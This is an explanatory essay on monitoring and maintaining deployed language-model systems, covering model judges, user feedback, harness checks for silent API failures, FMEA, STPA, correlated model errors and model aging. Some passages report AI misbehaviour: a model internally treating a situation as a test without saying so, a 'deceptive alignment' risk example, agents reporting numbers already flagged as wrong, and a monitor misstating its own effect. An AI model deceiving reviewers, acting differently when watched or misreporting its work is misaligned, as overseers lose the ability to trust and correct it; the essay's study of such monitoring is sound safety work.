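*UDHRBench* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which GPT-4, acting as a judge, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time. The study also found that model judges favoured longer answers and were influenced by the order in which they read them. An operator can detect the influence of order by running each comparison a second time with the answers swapped, which doubles the number of comparisons. *UDHRBench* also cites JudgeBench, a 2025 test on which judges often disagreed with one another and their ability varied by subject.

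Other information in the prompt can also affect judges' scores. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges on whether two database records describe the same thing. When the prompt revealed the expected answer, the judges' scores for non-matching pairs correlated well with people's scores (0.78 to 0.87), but their scores for matching pairs did not (0.23 to 0.41). People scored matching pairs so close to the maximum that there was little variation to correlate, which may explain part of this gap. Still, it seems wise to keep the expected answer out of the prompt.

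More seriously, judges can miss the error that matters. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had another model plant errors in a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions. In one example, the error removes the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so the command deletes every account. Two models, including the one that planted the errors, revised each answer twice, once with a simulated user's comment about the error and once without. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each model's two revisions.

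In 205 cases, the stronger of the two revising models fixed the error only when it had the comment. Gemini preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of these, and otherwise chose the wrong answer or called a tie. With the weaker revising model, the figure was 80.9%. On real conversations, the judge preferred the corrected answer in 34% and 54% of cases, but these two figures are less reliable because people often disagreed with the automatic labels for whether a problem had been fixed (κ = 0.24).

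Those labels also came from a model judge, but this judge had a description of the required fix. For the planted errors, its labels agreed well with people's (κ = 0.81). This is a good reason to prefer specific checks for failures the operator already knows about.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model judges answers less accurately when it can't correct them itself. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right answer on 87.7% of questions where it could fix the planted error unaided, and on 72.2% where it needed the comment to fix it. A judge similar to the deployed model may therefore miss many of that model's errors. Yang and colleagues add that judges may favour models from their own family.

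Adding more judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of a nine-judge panel at about two, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

All these judges can read only what the model writes, and models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Anthropic has developed tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that starts with two copies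 of the model. One learns to describe a list of numbers from the model's internal activity in words, and the other learns to recover the numbers from the description. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

Training rewards these descriptions if the numbers can be recovered from them, whether or not they are true, so a plausible description may still be wrong. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They also need access to the model's internal activity, which a travel agency using another company's model normally doesn't have.

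### What users do next

Users often react to a failure without making a formal complaint. They may repeat the question, correct the answer or say it is wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looks for such reactions in the message that follows each answer.

Many of these reactions don't indicate a failure. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has added a requirement that couldn't be inferred from the original request. In the real conversations that Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, a model classified only 47.9% of the negative reactions as ones that would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A person who reviewed a sample of these classifications marked 86.1% as correct.

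Relevant user reactions can make a revising model much more likely to fix a problem. The stronger model fixed the problem in 89% of real cases when it saw the user's message and 70% when it didn't. The weaker model improved from 26% to 53% with the message. These figures depend on the same unreliable labels as before, but the planted errors showed the same pattern.

Abandoned conversations are more ambiguous. A customer who leaves after receiving an itinerary may have everything they need, or they may have given up. The agency could check whether the customer later phoned its staff about the same trip. It could also compare the rate of abandoned conversations before and after a change to the assistant. A sudden increase would be worth investigating, even if no single abandoned conversation is strong evidence of failure.

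User signals are easy to collect, but they often arrive late and are of little help in detecting failures in hidden functions such as visa warnings. Reading the conversations can also invade customers' privacy, particularly when customers discuss their health or immigration status.

Studying groups of conversations is one way to protect privacy. A language model summarizes each conversation without names or other identifying details, and a program groups similar summaries. Staff see a description of a group only if it contains enough different customers. Anthropic built such a tool, Clio, in 2024 to study how people use Claude. The travel agency might discover a new group of customers asking what to do after an airline refused to let them board, even though nobody had thought to search for this problem.

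The protections also hide some failures. If the agency requires at least 50 customers in a group, it won't see a problem that affects ten. A summary may leave out the detail that made an answer wrong. Groups show only what people discussed, so somebody still has to check whether the assistant's answers were correct.

### Rules for valid results

Agents depend on data they request from other programs through interfaces called APIs. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs with slightly faulty requests. Eleven failed silently at least once, returning a success code with a plausible result that didn't answer the request. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, which made one count 691 times too large. Some cut lists short without warning or ignored a mistyped filter value.

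Such a result can look perfectly normal, so the researchers used rules that any correct result must satisfy. Suppose an agent asks a hotel service how many of its Lisbon hotels have step-free access, and the service ignores the access filter and returns 400, the number of all its Lisbon hotels. The *harness*, the code that runs the agent's requests, can then ask for the number without step-free access and the total. The counts should satisfy

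N(step-free) + N(not step-free) = N(all).

If the service fails to apply the filter again, the harness gets 400 + 400 on the left and 400 on the right, so it can detect the error without having the correct count.

To find out what agents do with this information, Dip and colleagues built a benchmark with faults inserted into their own APIs. The agents had to count the records that met two or three conditions. The table gives the average share of wrong answers across seven open models when a fault was present.

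| Protection | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| Advice from a model judge without the rule's results | 71.7% |
| Advice from a model judge with the rule's results | 71.2% |
| Warning that the result broke the rule | 70.1% |
| Warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Model judge with the rule's results, whose verdict the harness enforces | 6.1% |
| Harness withholds any count that breaks the rule | 1.7% |

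Given the rule's results, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agents still reported the flagged number in 77.4% of the runs it flagged. After a warning from the harness, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so the agents hadn't simply overlooked the warnings. They seem to have assumed they had to give a number.

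Permission to answer "cannot be determined" helped some models much more than others, and between 0% and 59% of answers were still wrong. It made almost no difference without evidence of a fault. When the harness withheld the suspect count, no model gave wrong answers in more than 4% of runs.

The tests also included three OpenAI models from the GPT-5.6 series, which newer models have since replaced. When warned and allowed to abstain, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 2.3% wrong answers, but Terra gave 35.9% and Luna 45.1%. When the harness withheld suspect counts, all three gave at most 1.4% wrong answers. Warnings that work with one model might therefore stop working when a developer switches to another.

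The main drawback of withholding is that users often get no answer. On the faulty tasks, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. If a quarter of the tasks involved a fault, protected agents would answer 67% of all tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while unprotected agents would answer 90% and get 24.6% of those wrong. Withholding is worthwhile when a wrong number could do serious harm, but perhaps not when a rough answer is enough. The rules also require extra API requests, but no extra model calls.

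A rule can't detect a fault that doesn't violate it. On six new kinds of fault, withholding reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%. A rule can also be violated when nothing is wrong. If the hotel service has no access information for some hotels, they may be missing from both of the first two counts, which would then add up to less than the total.

In a test on nine real APIs whose documentation contained a mistake, the full method reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. Rejecting any request that used a filter missing from the API's published list did just as well (21.0%). This simpler check is probably the better starting point for an operator wherever such a list exists.

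Actions need other rules. For example, after an agent reserves a hotel room, the harness can retrieve the reservation and compare its dates and price with the request. Dip and colleagues list this kind of check but didn't test it. The check would confirm that the reservation exists, but not that the customer wanted that hotel.

Investigating a bad action also requires a record of the steps that led to it. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank can't practically keep and process every model call, tool call and exchange between its agents, and that different companies often hold different parts of the record.

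### A monitor that reads as a user would

In Wu's earlier study of a personal assistant, a person reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor meant to automate some of that reading. It checks for cases where the assistant has turned an internal error into believable text, such as its report on a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face.

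The monitor first checks the text against five simple rules. Each rule is based on past incidents and looks for a sign such as an error code in the middle of a summary, or headings with nothing beneath them. If a rule matches, a language model reads the text and must quote the passage that shows the problem. A program then searches the text for the quotation and discards it if it doesn't appear word for word. Wu added this requirement after the monitor read only the first 2,000 characters of a complete document and reported that it had been cut short.

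When tested alone, the rules caught all six examples of known failures and raised no false alarms on four good summaries, but they missed all four examples of new kinds of failure. The language model might have detected some of those, but in normal operation it wouldn't have received them, because it checks only texts that a rule has flagged.

Wu then ran the monitor for 26 days without letting it affect anything, and for another 12 recorded days with its alerts switched on. It raised no alarms in either period. Wu had promised in advance not to present a lack of alarms as a success, so Wu reports no accuracy figure for live use. By 5 October the monitor had run for another 56 recorded days without an alarm.

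In those later weeks, the assistant's operator noticed that one nightly summary contained an invented credibility rating, and that other summaries took nearly all their citations from a single month. Wu wrote a new check for each problem. This suggests that it is sensible for the monitor to check for known failures every day while a person looks for new ones.

The monitor also cannot detect many failures, because they leave no text for a user to read. This was true of 16 of 24 past incidents in the assistant, such as when a program had stopped or a backup had never run. The monitor's main advantage is its low cost, since it makes no calls to a language model on days when the rules find nothing.

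### When the monitor fails

Wu also documents ten silent failures in the monitor itself. For five days it read the output of three disabled jobs and recorded each run as successful. For about two months, its own tests added invented failures to the real records. The setting meant to turn on its alerts wasn't connected to anything. After Wu fixed that, the monitor's findings had no effect on the assistant's quality scores for a day, although its reports stated that they did. The monitor also twice reported that a working part of the assistant had failed.

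The monitor's normal operation didn't reveal any of the ten failures. People found them by examining its code and records or by reading its reports sceptically. Wu and Anthropic's Claude built the monitor, assessed it and wrote the paper together, so there may have been other failures that neither noticed.

Monitoring is a hidden function, like fire detection in an aircraft engine. Twelve days without an alarm could mean that the assistant had no relevant failures, that the monitor couldn't detect them, or that its alerts weren't reaching anyone.

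Operators can distinguish these possibilities by introducing errors on purpose. The travel agency could copy 50 conversations that contain a correct visa warning, delete the warning from each copy and run its monitor on the copies. If the monitor flags all 50, the agency can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 6% of such errors. The agency should also mix in unaltered conversations, because otherwise a monitor that flagged everything would pass.

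Someone has to confirm that the planted errors really are errors. When people reviewed a sample of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' altered answers, they judged that 92.2% of the technical answers were now wrong, but only 59.4% of the creative pieces were. The agency must also keep its test conversations out of its real statistics, or it will repeat one of Wu's mistakes.

After discovering the 67 checks that had run no code, Wu adopted a related technique, disabling one rule at a time and checking that the failure it was meant to catch then went undetected. All six known examples did, which confirmed that each detection depended on the intended rule.

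A test of one component can still miss a fault elsewhere in the system. Wu's assistant had an alert meant to fire when all its language models became unavailable. The alert searched a log for a phrase that the logging program had never written, but its test passed because the test supplied the phrase. To catch the mismatch, the operator would have had to cut off the language models in a test copy of the whole system and check whether the alert reached a person.

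Planted errors can test only for failures that somebody has thought of, so people also need to examine how each check works. Wu did this by asking what a check would report if the thing it was checking had already failed. One program that verified an audit log would have reported no problems even after someone had deleted the entire log.

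## How does failure mode and effects analysis apply to a learned component?

An operator needs a list of what could go wrong before deciding which errors to plant. Engineers draw up such lists using a standard procedure called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A *failure mode* is a distinct way in which a function can be lost or degraded.

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual steps. A team lists the functions of a system, or the steps of a process, and asks how each could go wrong. For each failure mode, it records the effect and scores its severity from 1 to 10, then records the cause and scores how often that is likely to occur. Finally, it lists the checks that might catch the failure and scores how hard detection would be, where 10 means that nobody is likely to notice. The team multiplies the three scores to get a *risk priority number*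 and starts with the failure mode that has the highest. The first five of the seven maintenance questions cover much the same steps, without the scores.

Two rows for the travel assistant might look like this, with illustrative scores for severity (S), occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D).

| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing check | S | O | D | S × O × D | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
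| Warn about entry requirements | No warning to a traveller who needs a visa | The rule changed after the model's training | Airline refuses boarding and the trip is lost | Weekly test trips | 8 | 5 | 8 | 320 | Have ordinary software look up the rules |
| Suggest nothing dangerous | Itinerary uses a mountain road in avalanche season | The model learned from descriptions of the road in summer | Customer or rescuers could die | Script compares every road with official closures before the customer sees the plan | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 | Test the script regularly with roads known to be closed |

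The missed visa warning scores 8 for detection because customers rarely notice it in time and the weekly tests cover only the trips on the agency's list. The dangerous road scores 2 because a script checks every plan. If the script stops working, that score will be wrong and nobody will notice in normal use.

### An early medical example

In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) applied FMEA to a hospital process that includes a trained model. They borrowed the method from radiotherapy departments, which use it to manage complicated and dangerous machines. In their example, a model looks for tumours in a scan, a physician interprets the result, and the hospital decides on treatment.

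An occurrence score of 1 means that a failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and 10 means more than 5%. For detection, 1 means that fewer than one failure in 10,000 would go unnoticed, and 10 means more than one in five. Severity runs from no effect to catastrophic. Mercolli and colleagues gave three causes for a faulty prediction:

| Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
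|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Model that small changes in the input can upset | 8 | 3 | 10 | 240 |
| Input outside the range the model was built for | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |

The 240 is cautious because, without evidence that the model was robust, they assumed it wasn't and that its mistakes would be hard to spot. The 30 looks optimistic. A physician would probably notice if the model had received the wrong kind of scan, but might not notice the effect of a new scanner whose images look normal.

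Mercolli and colleagues warn against reusing their scores, which they made up for a generic process. They add that a full analysis takes a lot of time, that scores are subjective when failure data is missing, and that multiplying the scores may not make sense.

### Why multiplying the scores misleads

The last of these doubts is justified. The avalanche road scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, for a product of 40. Suppose the assistant also writes itineraries that are too crowded to enjoy, and the agency scores this failure 4 on all three scales. The product is 64, so the agency would address the crowded itineraries before the road that could kill someone.

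The scores are ranks, and multiplying them treats them as amounts. A severity of 10 isn't two and a half times as bad as a severity of 4. In the medical example, moving from the bottom to the top of the occurrence scale multiplies the score by 10 but the frequency by at least 500. A one-point improvement also reduces the product by a larger proportion at the low end of a scale. Lowering a detection score from 2 to 1 halves the product, while lowering it from 10 to 9 reduces the product by only a tenth.

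A simple remedy is to sort by severity first and look at every failure that could kill someone, whatever its other scores. Within a severity level, the agency can use real frequencies, where it has them, to estimate the probability that a failure occurs and the probability that no check catches it when it does. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the probability that the failure reaches a customer.

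### Is "wrong output" a precise enough failure mode?

ISO 26262, the carmakers' safety standard, requires analyses such as FMEA, so the car industry had to ask early on whether a trained model needs a different kind. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argued in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that it doesn't. They accepted that trained models have their own faults, such as a flawed training set or an unsuitable network structure, but thought such faults could only raise the model's error rate. Each error is an incorrect output for some input, as are most failures of ordinary software, so they concluded that the existing analysis applies.

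Failure mode and effects analysis can treat the effects of a learned component's failures like those of any other component. An airline will turn away a traveller who wasn't told to get a visa, whether a clerk forgot the rule, a programmer mistyped it or a model never learned it. A team can therefore list most of the ways an assistant could fail its customers, and the effects of each, without knowing how the model works.

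However, "incorrect output" is too coarse to give a severity score. A pedestrian detector can miss a person, report one who isn't there or put a real one in the wrong place, and the car will react differently in each case. Timing also matters, so Czarnecki, who worked on the 2017 paper, later joined Kuwajima in describing failures as patterns of errors over time, such as the total time for which a detector misses an obstacle while the car approaches it. They find failure modes by applying guide words like "no", "more" and "less" to what the car should do, which yields no braking, too much braking and too little braking.

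Khlaaf makes a more basic objection, that FMEA was designed for hardware. Hardware parts break at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and go away only when somebody changes the design. Trained models are even harder to analyse, because their designers decide how they learn but not what they learn. Khlaaf also argues that studying parts separately misses failures that emerge from the whole system.

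This is a strong argument against treating the occurrence score as a fixed property of the model. An assistant that doesn't know a new visa rule may fail nearly every traveller the rule affects, so the frequency of failure depends mostly on how many of them ask. The argument is weaker against the rest of the table, because recording that a missed warning makes someone lose a holiday doesn't require any assumption about random breakage.

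The cause column also needs more thought than it does for most hardware. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 160 papers and code repositories and traced failures of AI services to data, development, deployment, networks and outside attacks. Deployment faults alone include an outdated model, a wrong file path and too little computing power. If a row gives the cause as "model error", a reader can't tell which of these to fix.

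### Catalogues of failure modes

Published lists can help a team think of causes it would otherwise miss. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists 11 kinds of deliberate attack and six kinds of unintended failure. In seven of the 11 attacks, the attacker doesn't break into anything in the usual sense. For example, an attacker can copy a model by sending it ordinary queries and studying the answers. In the unintended failures, a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

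A newer list, in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), covers 12 failure modes of language models and agents, with typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. In one, an agent keeps relying on outdated or planted information in its memory. Causes include a memory that never discards anything, and one warning sign is that the same unsupported statement keeps recurring.

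Both catalogues mix failure modes with causes. Siva Kumar and colleagues include "incomplete testing", which harms a customer only when the assistant gets something wrong. A team that copied these entries into its failure mode column could end up with a long table that left out missed visa warnings. The team would do better to start from its own list of functions and use the catalogues to fill in the causes.

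### Applications to language models and agents

Recent uses of FMEA on language models are mostly proposals. Pan and colleagues give no severity, occurrence or detection scores for their 12 failure modes, and none of their three case studies involves a language model.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) includes a worked example in which the component is the training meant to make a model behave well. The failure mode is "deceptive alignment", meaning here that training has rewarded outputs that trick human reviewers, and the model later takes harmful actions to pursue its own goals. The example rates severity as catastrophic, occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. The entry makes the worry clear, but nobody could turn "low but non-zero" into a useful score between 1 and 10. Ranking by severity would still put this failure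 at the top.

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring method from Reins AI, the company where most of them work. They used FMEA-style severity levels to sort warnings about an agent that audits company documents. The agent processed 120 sets of invented documents, 100 of them in two versions, one clean and one with a planted error, for a total of 220 runs. Its monitors produced 10,453 findings. A rule sent people the 243 findings ranked as critical and left the rest to automatic tracking, so people had to read only about 2% of the findings.

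This saved a lot of reading but didn't find the planted errors. The agent treated every document as an invoice, which produced so many findings that runs with planted errors looked the same as clean ones. Of the 243 findings that went to people, 220 came from a mistake in the test software, which had counted hidden files as documents. Severity levels can rank findings, but they can't reveal a failure that the monitors didn't detect. The test used severity alone because Boston and colleagues had no realistic data on how often each problem would occur in use.

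None of these papers compares a team that used FMEA with one that didn't, so they provide no evidence that it helps people find more failures in language models.

### Fault trees and copies of one model

FMEA works forwards from a failure to its effects, while a *fault tree* works back from a bad outcome to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An "or" in the tree means any one of several causes is enough, and an "and" means they must all occur together.

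In the medical example, the model causes a wrong prescription only if its output is wrong and the physician doesn't notice. Mercolli and colleagues suggest that a hospital could concentrate its checks on the physician's review and then lower the model's detection score. But the benefit depends on whether the two failures are independent. Suppose the model is wrong on 5% of scans and physicians miss 10% of problems overall. If the failures are independent, both occur on 0.5% of scans. If the scans the model gets wrong are also harder for physicians, who miss 40% of the problems in them, both occur on 2%. Physicians may also check less carefully once they trust the model. Salay and colleagues warned of a similar problem with drivers, who may stop watching the road when they overestimate what the car can do.

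Hardware fault trees usually use a failure rate for each part from a data sheet. A trained model has no such fixed rate, because how often it fails depends on the cases it receives. If travellers with refugee documents grew from 4% of the travel assistant's relevant conversations to 20%, its overall miss rate would rise from about 2% to 5.8%.

The problem is worst when designers rely on several copies of a model. Suppose three copies each miss 2% of visa warnings, and the agency follows the majority. If the copies fail independently, at least two of them fail together with probability

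3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%,

which looks like a huge improvement. But copies that learned the same outdated rule will all miss the same warnings. If a quarter of each copy's failures come from a shared cause, the majority fails about 0.57% of the time, nearly five times as often. If all the failures are shared, the rate stays at 2%.

The rate of wrong majorities can be even higher. The three copies have six failures per 100 conversations between them, and a wrong majority takes at least two, so there could be as many as three wrong majorities per 100. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) builds on classical bounds of this kind to give guarantees for systems of several agents. Because the bounds hold however the failures are related, the guarantee can be weak, as it is here.

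*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written separately failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Bishop later identified gaps and ambiguities in the specification as an important source of shared faults, which is a concern for systems whose specification is always incomplete. Hatton found that several versions can still be worth having when their failures are related.

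Language models from different companies share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, so better models may not prevent shared errors.

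Different models can also go wrong together because they read the same bad information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives examples such as a corrupted search index and a shared tool. If the agency asked three companies' models to check a trip against the same outdated list of visa rules, their agreement would be little evidence that the trip met the current rules.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) includes shared failures in a formal model of a voting system. Three AI models read web pages about nine chemicals and extracted the official hazard statements, ten times for each chemical. For chemicals with more than one statement, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 69 and the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once in 70 runs. Voting protected the system well against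 the weakest model, but using GPT-5-mini alone would have worked at least as well.

The one failed vote happened because a request to Gemini got no reply. The two remaining models then had to agree, and one of them left out a statement. Voting adds a step that can fail, and using more models doesn't help with that. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that if this step failed on 5% of requests, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

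The experiment is small, though the repeated runs make it look larger. All seven of Gemini's failures concerned one chemical, so they are closer to one failure than to seven. The vote also did better than expected from the models' separate results, because Gemini and Qwen happened to fail on different chemicals. Voting helps when models fail on different cases, and an operator has to check that they do.

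### Looking for unsafe control instead of broken parts

Leveson later developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control instead of starting from the system's parts. Control can fail even when every part works. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that finds an old version of a procedure. A language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing, although no single component appears to have failed. ISO 21448 covers similar cases under the term "functional insufficiency".

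An STPA team first identifies the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back to each controller. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that a controller can be a person, a team, a program or an agent built on a language model. Next, the team asks how each instruction or action could be unsafe. The method's handbook, which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) quotes, lists four ways this can happen. Finally, the team works out why each unsafe action might happen.

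For the visa warning, the four ways are easy to fill in:

- The assistant gives no warning.
- It gives a warning that causes harm, for instance by sending the customer to apply for the wrong visa.
- It gives the warning after the customer has paid.
- It stops too soon, covering the first country of a trip and not the second.

An FMEA could produce the same list, but the difference is clearer one level up, where the agency controls the assistant by editing its prompt. If complaints about refused boarding go to the call centre and never reach the person who edits the prompt, the agency can't correct the assistant. The diagram shows this missing connection, whereas an FMEA of the model has no row for it.

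Rismani and colleagues compared the two methods on a text-to-image system. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such systems and held workshops with 15 artists. Then they analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters, and using the product to plan a film. FMEA yielded 22, 14 and 11 failure modes at the three stages, and STPA yielded 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, a total of 47 for each method.

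The lists overlapped: both included the possibility that a filter for non-English text might delete new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. STPA also identified problems between teams. The ethics team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them, and the product team might never see what the filters had blocked.

This comparison is more an illustration than a test. One person led all six analyses, which took 10 to 12 hours each, and could easily have carried ideas from one to the next. Neither list was complete, and nobody checked which problems later occurred. The equal totals also mean little, since one entry may matter more than ten others.

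*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) provides a fairer comparison, although it used conventional software. Twenty-one students applied FMEA, fault trees and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a system that prevents aircraft collisions. The students identified more distinct safety requirements with STPA but took longer, and they found the three methods about equally easy to use. Students with little experience may not be typical of safety engineers, and a longer list of requirements doesn't necessarily prevent more accidents.

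STPA also needs some adjustment for trained models. Analysts can read the rules an ordinary controller follows to find out why it might act unsafely. *RL-STPA* (2026), on controllers trained by trial and error, points out that analysts must reinterpret the steps when a neural network makes the decisions. The last step, finding the reasons for unsafe actions, is the hardest because those reasons may be hidden in the network.

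STPA doesn't estimate likelihood, so the agency can't use it to decide which problem to fix first. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting STPA before FMEA, because how teams and programs fit together is often harder to change later than any one part. The travel agency could begin with a diagram of the whole service, including the call centre and the source of its visa rules, and then write FMEA rows for the functions where a failure would do most harm. Both methods depend on an accurate description of the system. If the diagram shows complaints reaching the person who edits the prompt when in practice they don't, the analysis will miss the problem.

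## When should a learned system be checked, retrained or rolled back?

The travel agency's failure analysis ended with a list of actions, including weekly test trips for the visa warning and regular tests of the script that blocks closed roads. The agency still has to decide whether weekly tests are frequent enough, and whether to replace the assistant's model now and then even if nothing seems wrong. Airlines had to make the same decisions about engines and brakes, and Nowlan and Heap worked out rules for making them.

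### Four maintenance tasks

According to Nowlan and Heap, mechanics can perform only four kinds of scheduled task. Each has a rough equivalent for a learned system.

| Task | Aircraft example | When it is suitable | Learned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect for a potential failure | Measure the wear on brake linings | A detectable sign appears a fairly consistent time before the failure | Track error rates or calibration |
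| Rework at a fixed age | Overhaul a worn part | Failures become much more likely at a known age, most items reach that age, and the work restores their original condition | Retrain on a schedule |
| Discard at a fixed age | Throw away a turbine disk before metal fatigue can break it | As for rework, or the failure would be dangerous and tests show none before the limit | Replace the model on a fixed date |
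| Look for a failure that has already happened | Test the fire-warning system before a flight | The crew wouldn't notice the failure, and no other task works | Audit visa warnings; feed planted errors to a monitor |

Nowlan and Heap prefer inspection wherever it works, because mechanics then remove only the items that show signs of failing, whereas a fixed age limit makes them remove healthy items too. If a failure could kill someone and no maintenance task makes it unlikely enough, designers have to change the equipment. If a failure would only cost money, the airline should do the maintenance only when it costs less than the failures it prevents.

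The comparison with aircraft fails in two ways. First, a model's parameters don't wear out with use as turbine blades do. A model becomes outdated because the world changes, so its age is only a rough measure of how much has changed since its training. Second, engines fail at different times, so an airline can learn from the early failures while most of its fleet still works. When a visa rule changes, however, every copy of a model that learned the old rule starts giving wrong answers about it on the same day.

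Retraining produces a different model, which may have lost something that users relied on, whereas a retreaded tyre does the same job as before. For example, the product descriptions became harder to skim after an update to gpt-4o.

### Why most aircraft parts have no useful age limit

Airlines once assumed that every part had a right age for an overhaul. To test this, United Airlines plotted how likely each type of component was to fail at each age, given that it had survived that long. For 89% of the types, the probability settled at a constant level, so an old component was no more likely to fail than a younger one. Only 6% had a clear age at which they wore out. The other 5% became steadily more likely to fail but had no such age.

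A complex item can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, so its failures are spread over its whole life. Simple items such as tyres and brake pads are more predictable because they have few ways to fail.

Nowlan and Heap show how an age limit would affect one type of jet engine. Without a limit, about 552 engines fail and go to the workshop per million hours of flying. If the airline also reworks every engine that reaches 2,000 hours, failures drop to about 416, but another 302 engines go to the workshop without having failed. The limit therefore prevents about 136 failures but adds about 166 workshop visits.

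Overhauls can also cause failures, since many items are most likely to fail just after installation. The Department of the Army's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM) for Command, Control, Communications, Computer, Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance* (2003) warns that preventive maintenance often made equipment worse by giving mechanics more chances to damage it. The manual also reports that the maintenance programme for the DC-8 airliner, developed under the old approach, included overhauls of 339 items, while the programme for the later DC-10, which used a forerunner of Nowlan and Heap's method, included seven.

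The 89% figure is for aircraft parts and can't be applied to models. But an operator who plans to retrain every year should ask, as United did, whether failures become more likely at that age.

### Do models get worse with age?

Vela, Sharp and colleagues made an early attempt to answer this question in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022). They called the decline in a model's quality over time "AI aging" and defined a model's age as the time since its last training. They tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. In each of thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and measured the quality of its predictions for a randomly chosen later date. Quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

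That percentage doesn't show how much or how soon the models got worse, which varied widely. Some models were as accurate after several years as at the start. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. Vela and colleagues conclude that changes in the data can't fully explain such failures. This seems too strong, because although they excluded datasets in which the predicted quantity changed abruptly, its relation to the inputs could still have shifted gradually.

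Newer results suggest that how much performance a model loses over time depends heavily on the task. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on data up to a certain date and tested them on later periods. One task was to classify American school portraits from 1905 to 2013 as male or female. The networks that did best on portraits from their training period scored about 93% on those and 79% on later ones, a drop of almost 14 percentage points. On the task of sorting scientific papers by subject, most models lost only about three points.

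Holzinger and Colletti warn that the model with the best test score is often the least robust once deployed. They are right about the size of the decline, but a model that declines more can still perform better. On the portraits, the steadiest model fell from 69% to 62%, while another lost more but still scored 79%, so a user would have been better off with it on average.

*RegimeFormer* (2026) describes a protein model that barely got worse over time, since the way a protein responds to a mutation doesn't change. On laboratory results released after the model's training, its average rank correlation with the measurements fell by only 0.006, which could easily be chance.

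The training method can also affect how fast performance declines. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a clinical model trained on a single year of records lost 11.5% of its performance within two years at a second hospital system, while a model designed to handle drift lost 2.64%.

*Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports that large language models also do worse on material produced after their training, and that their cost makes frequent retraining impractical.

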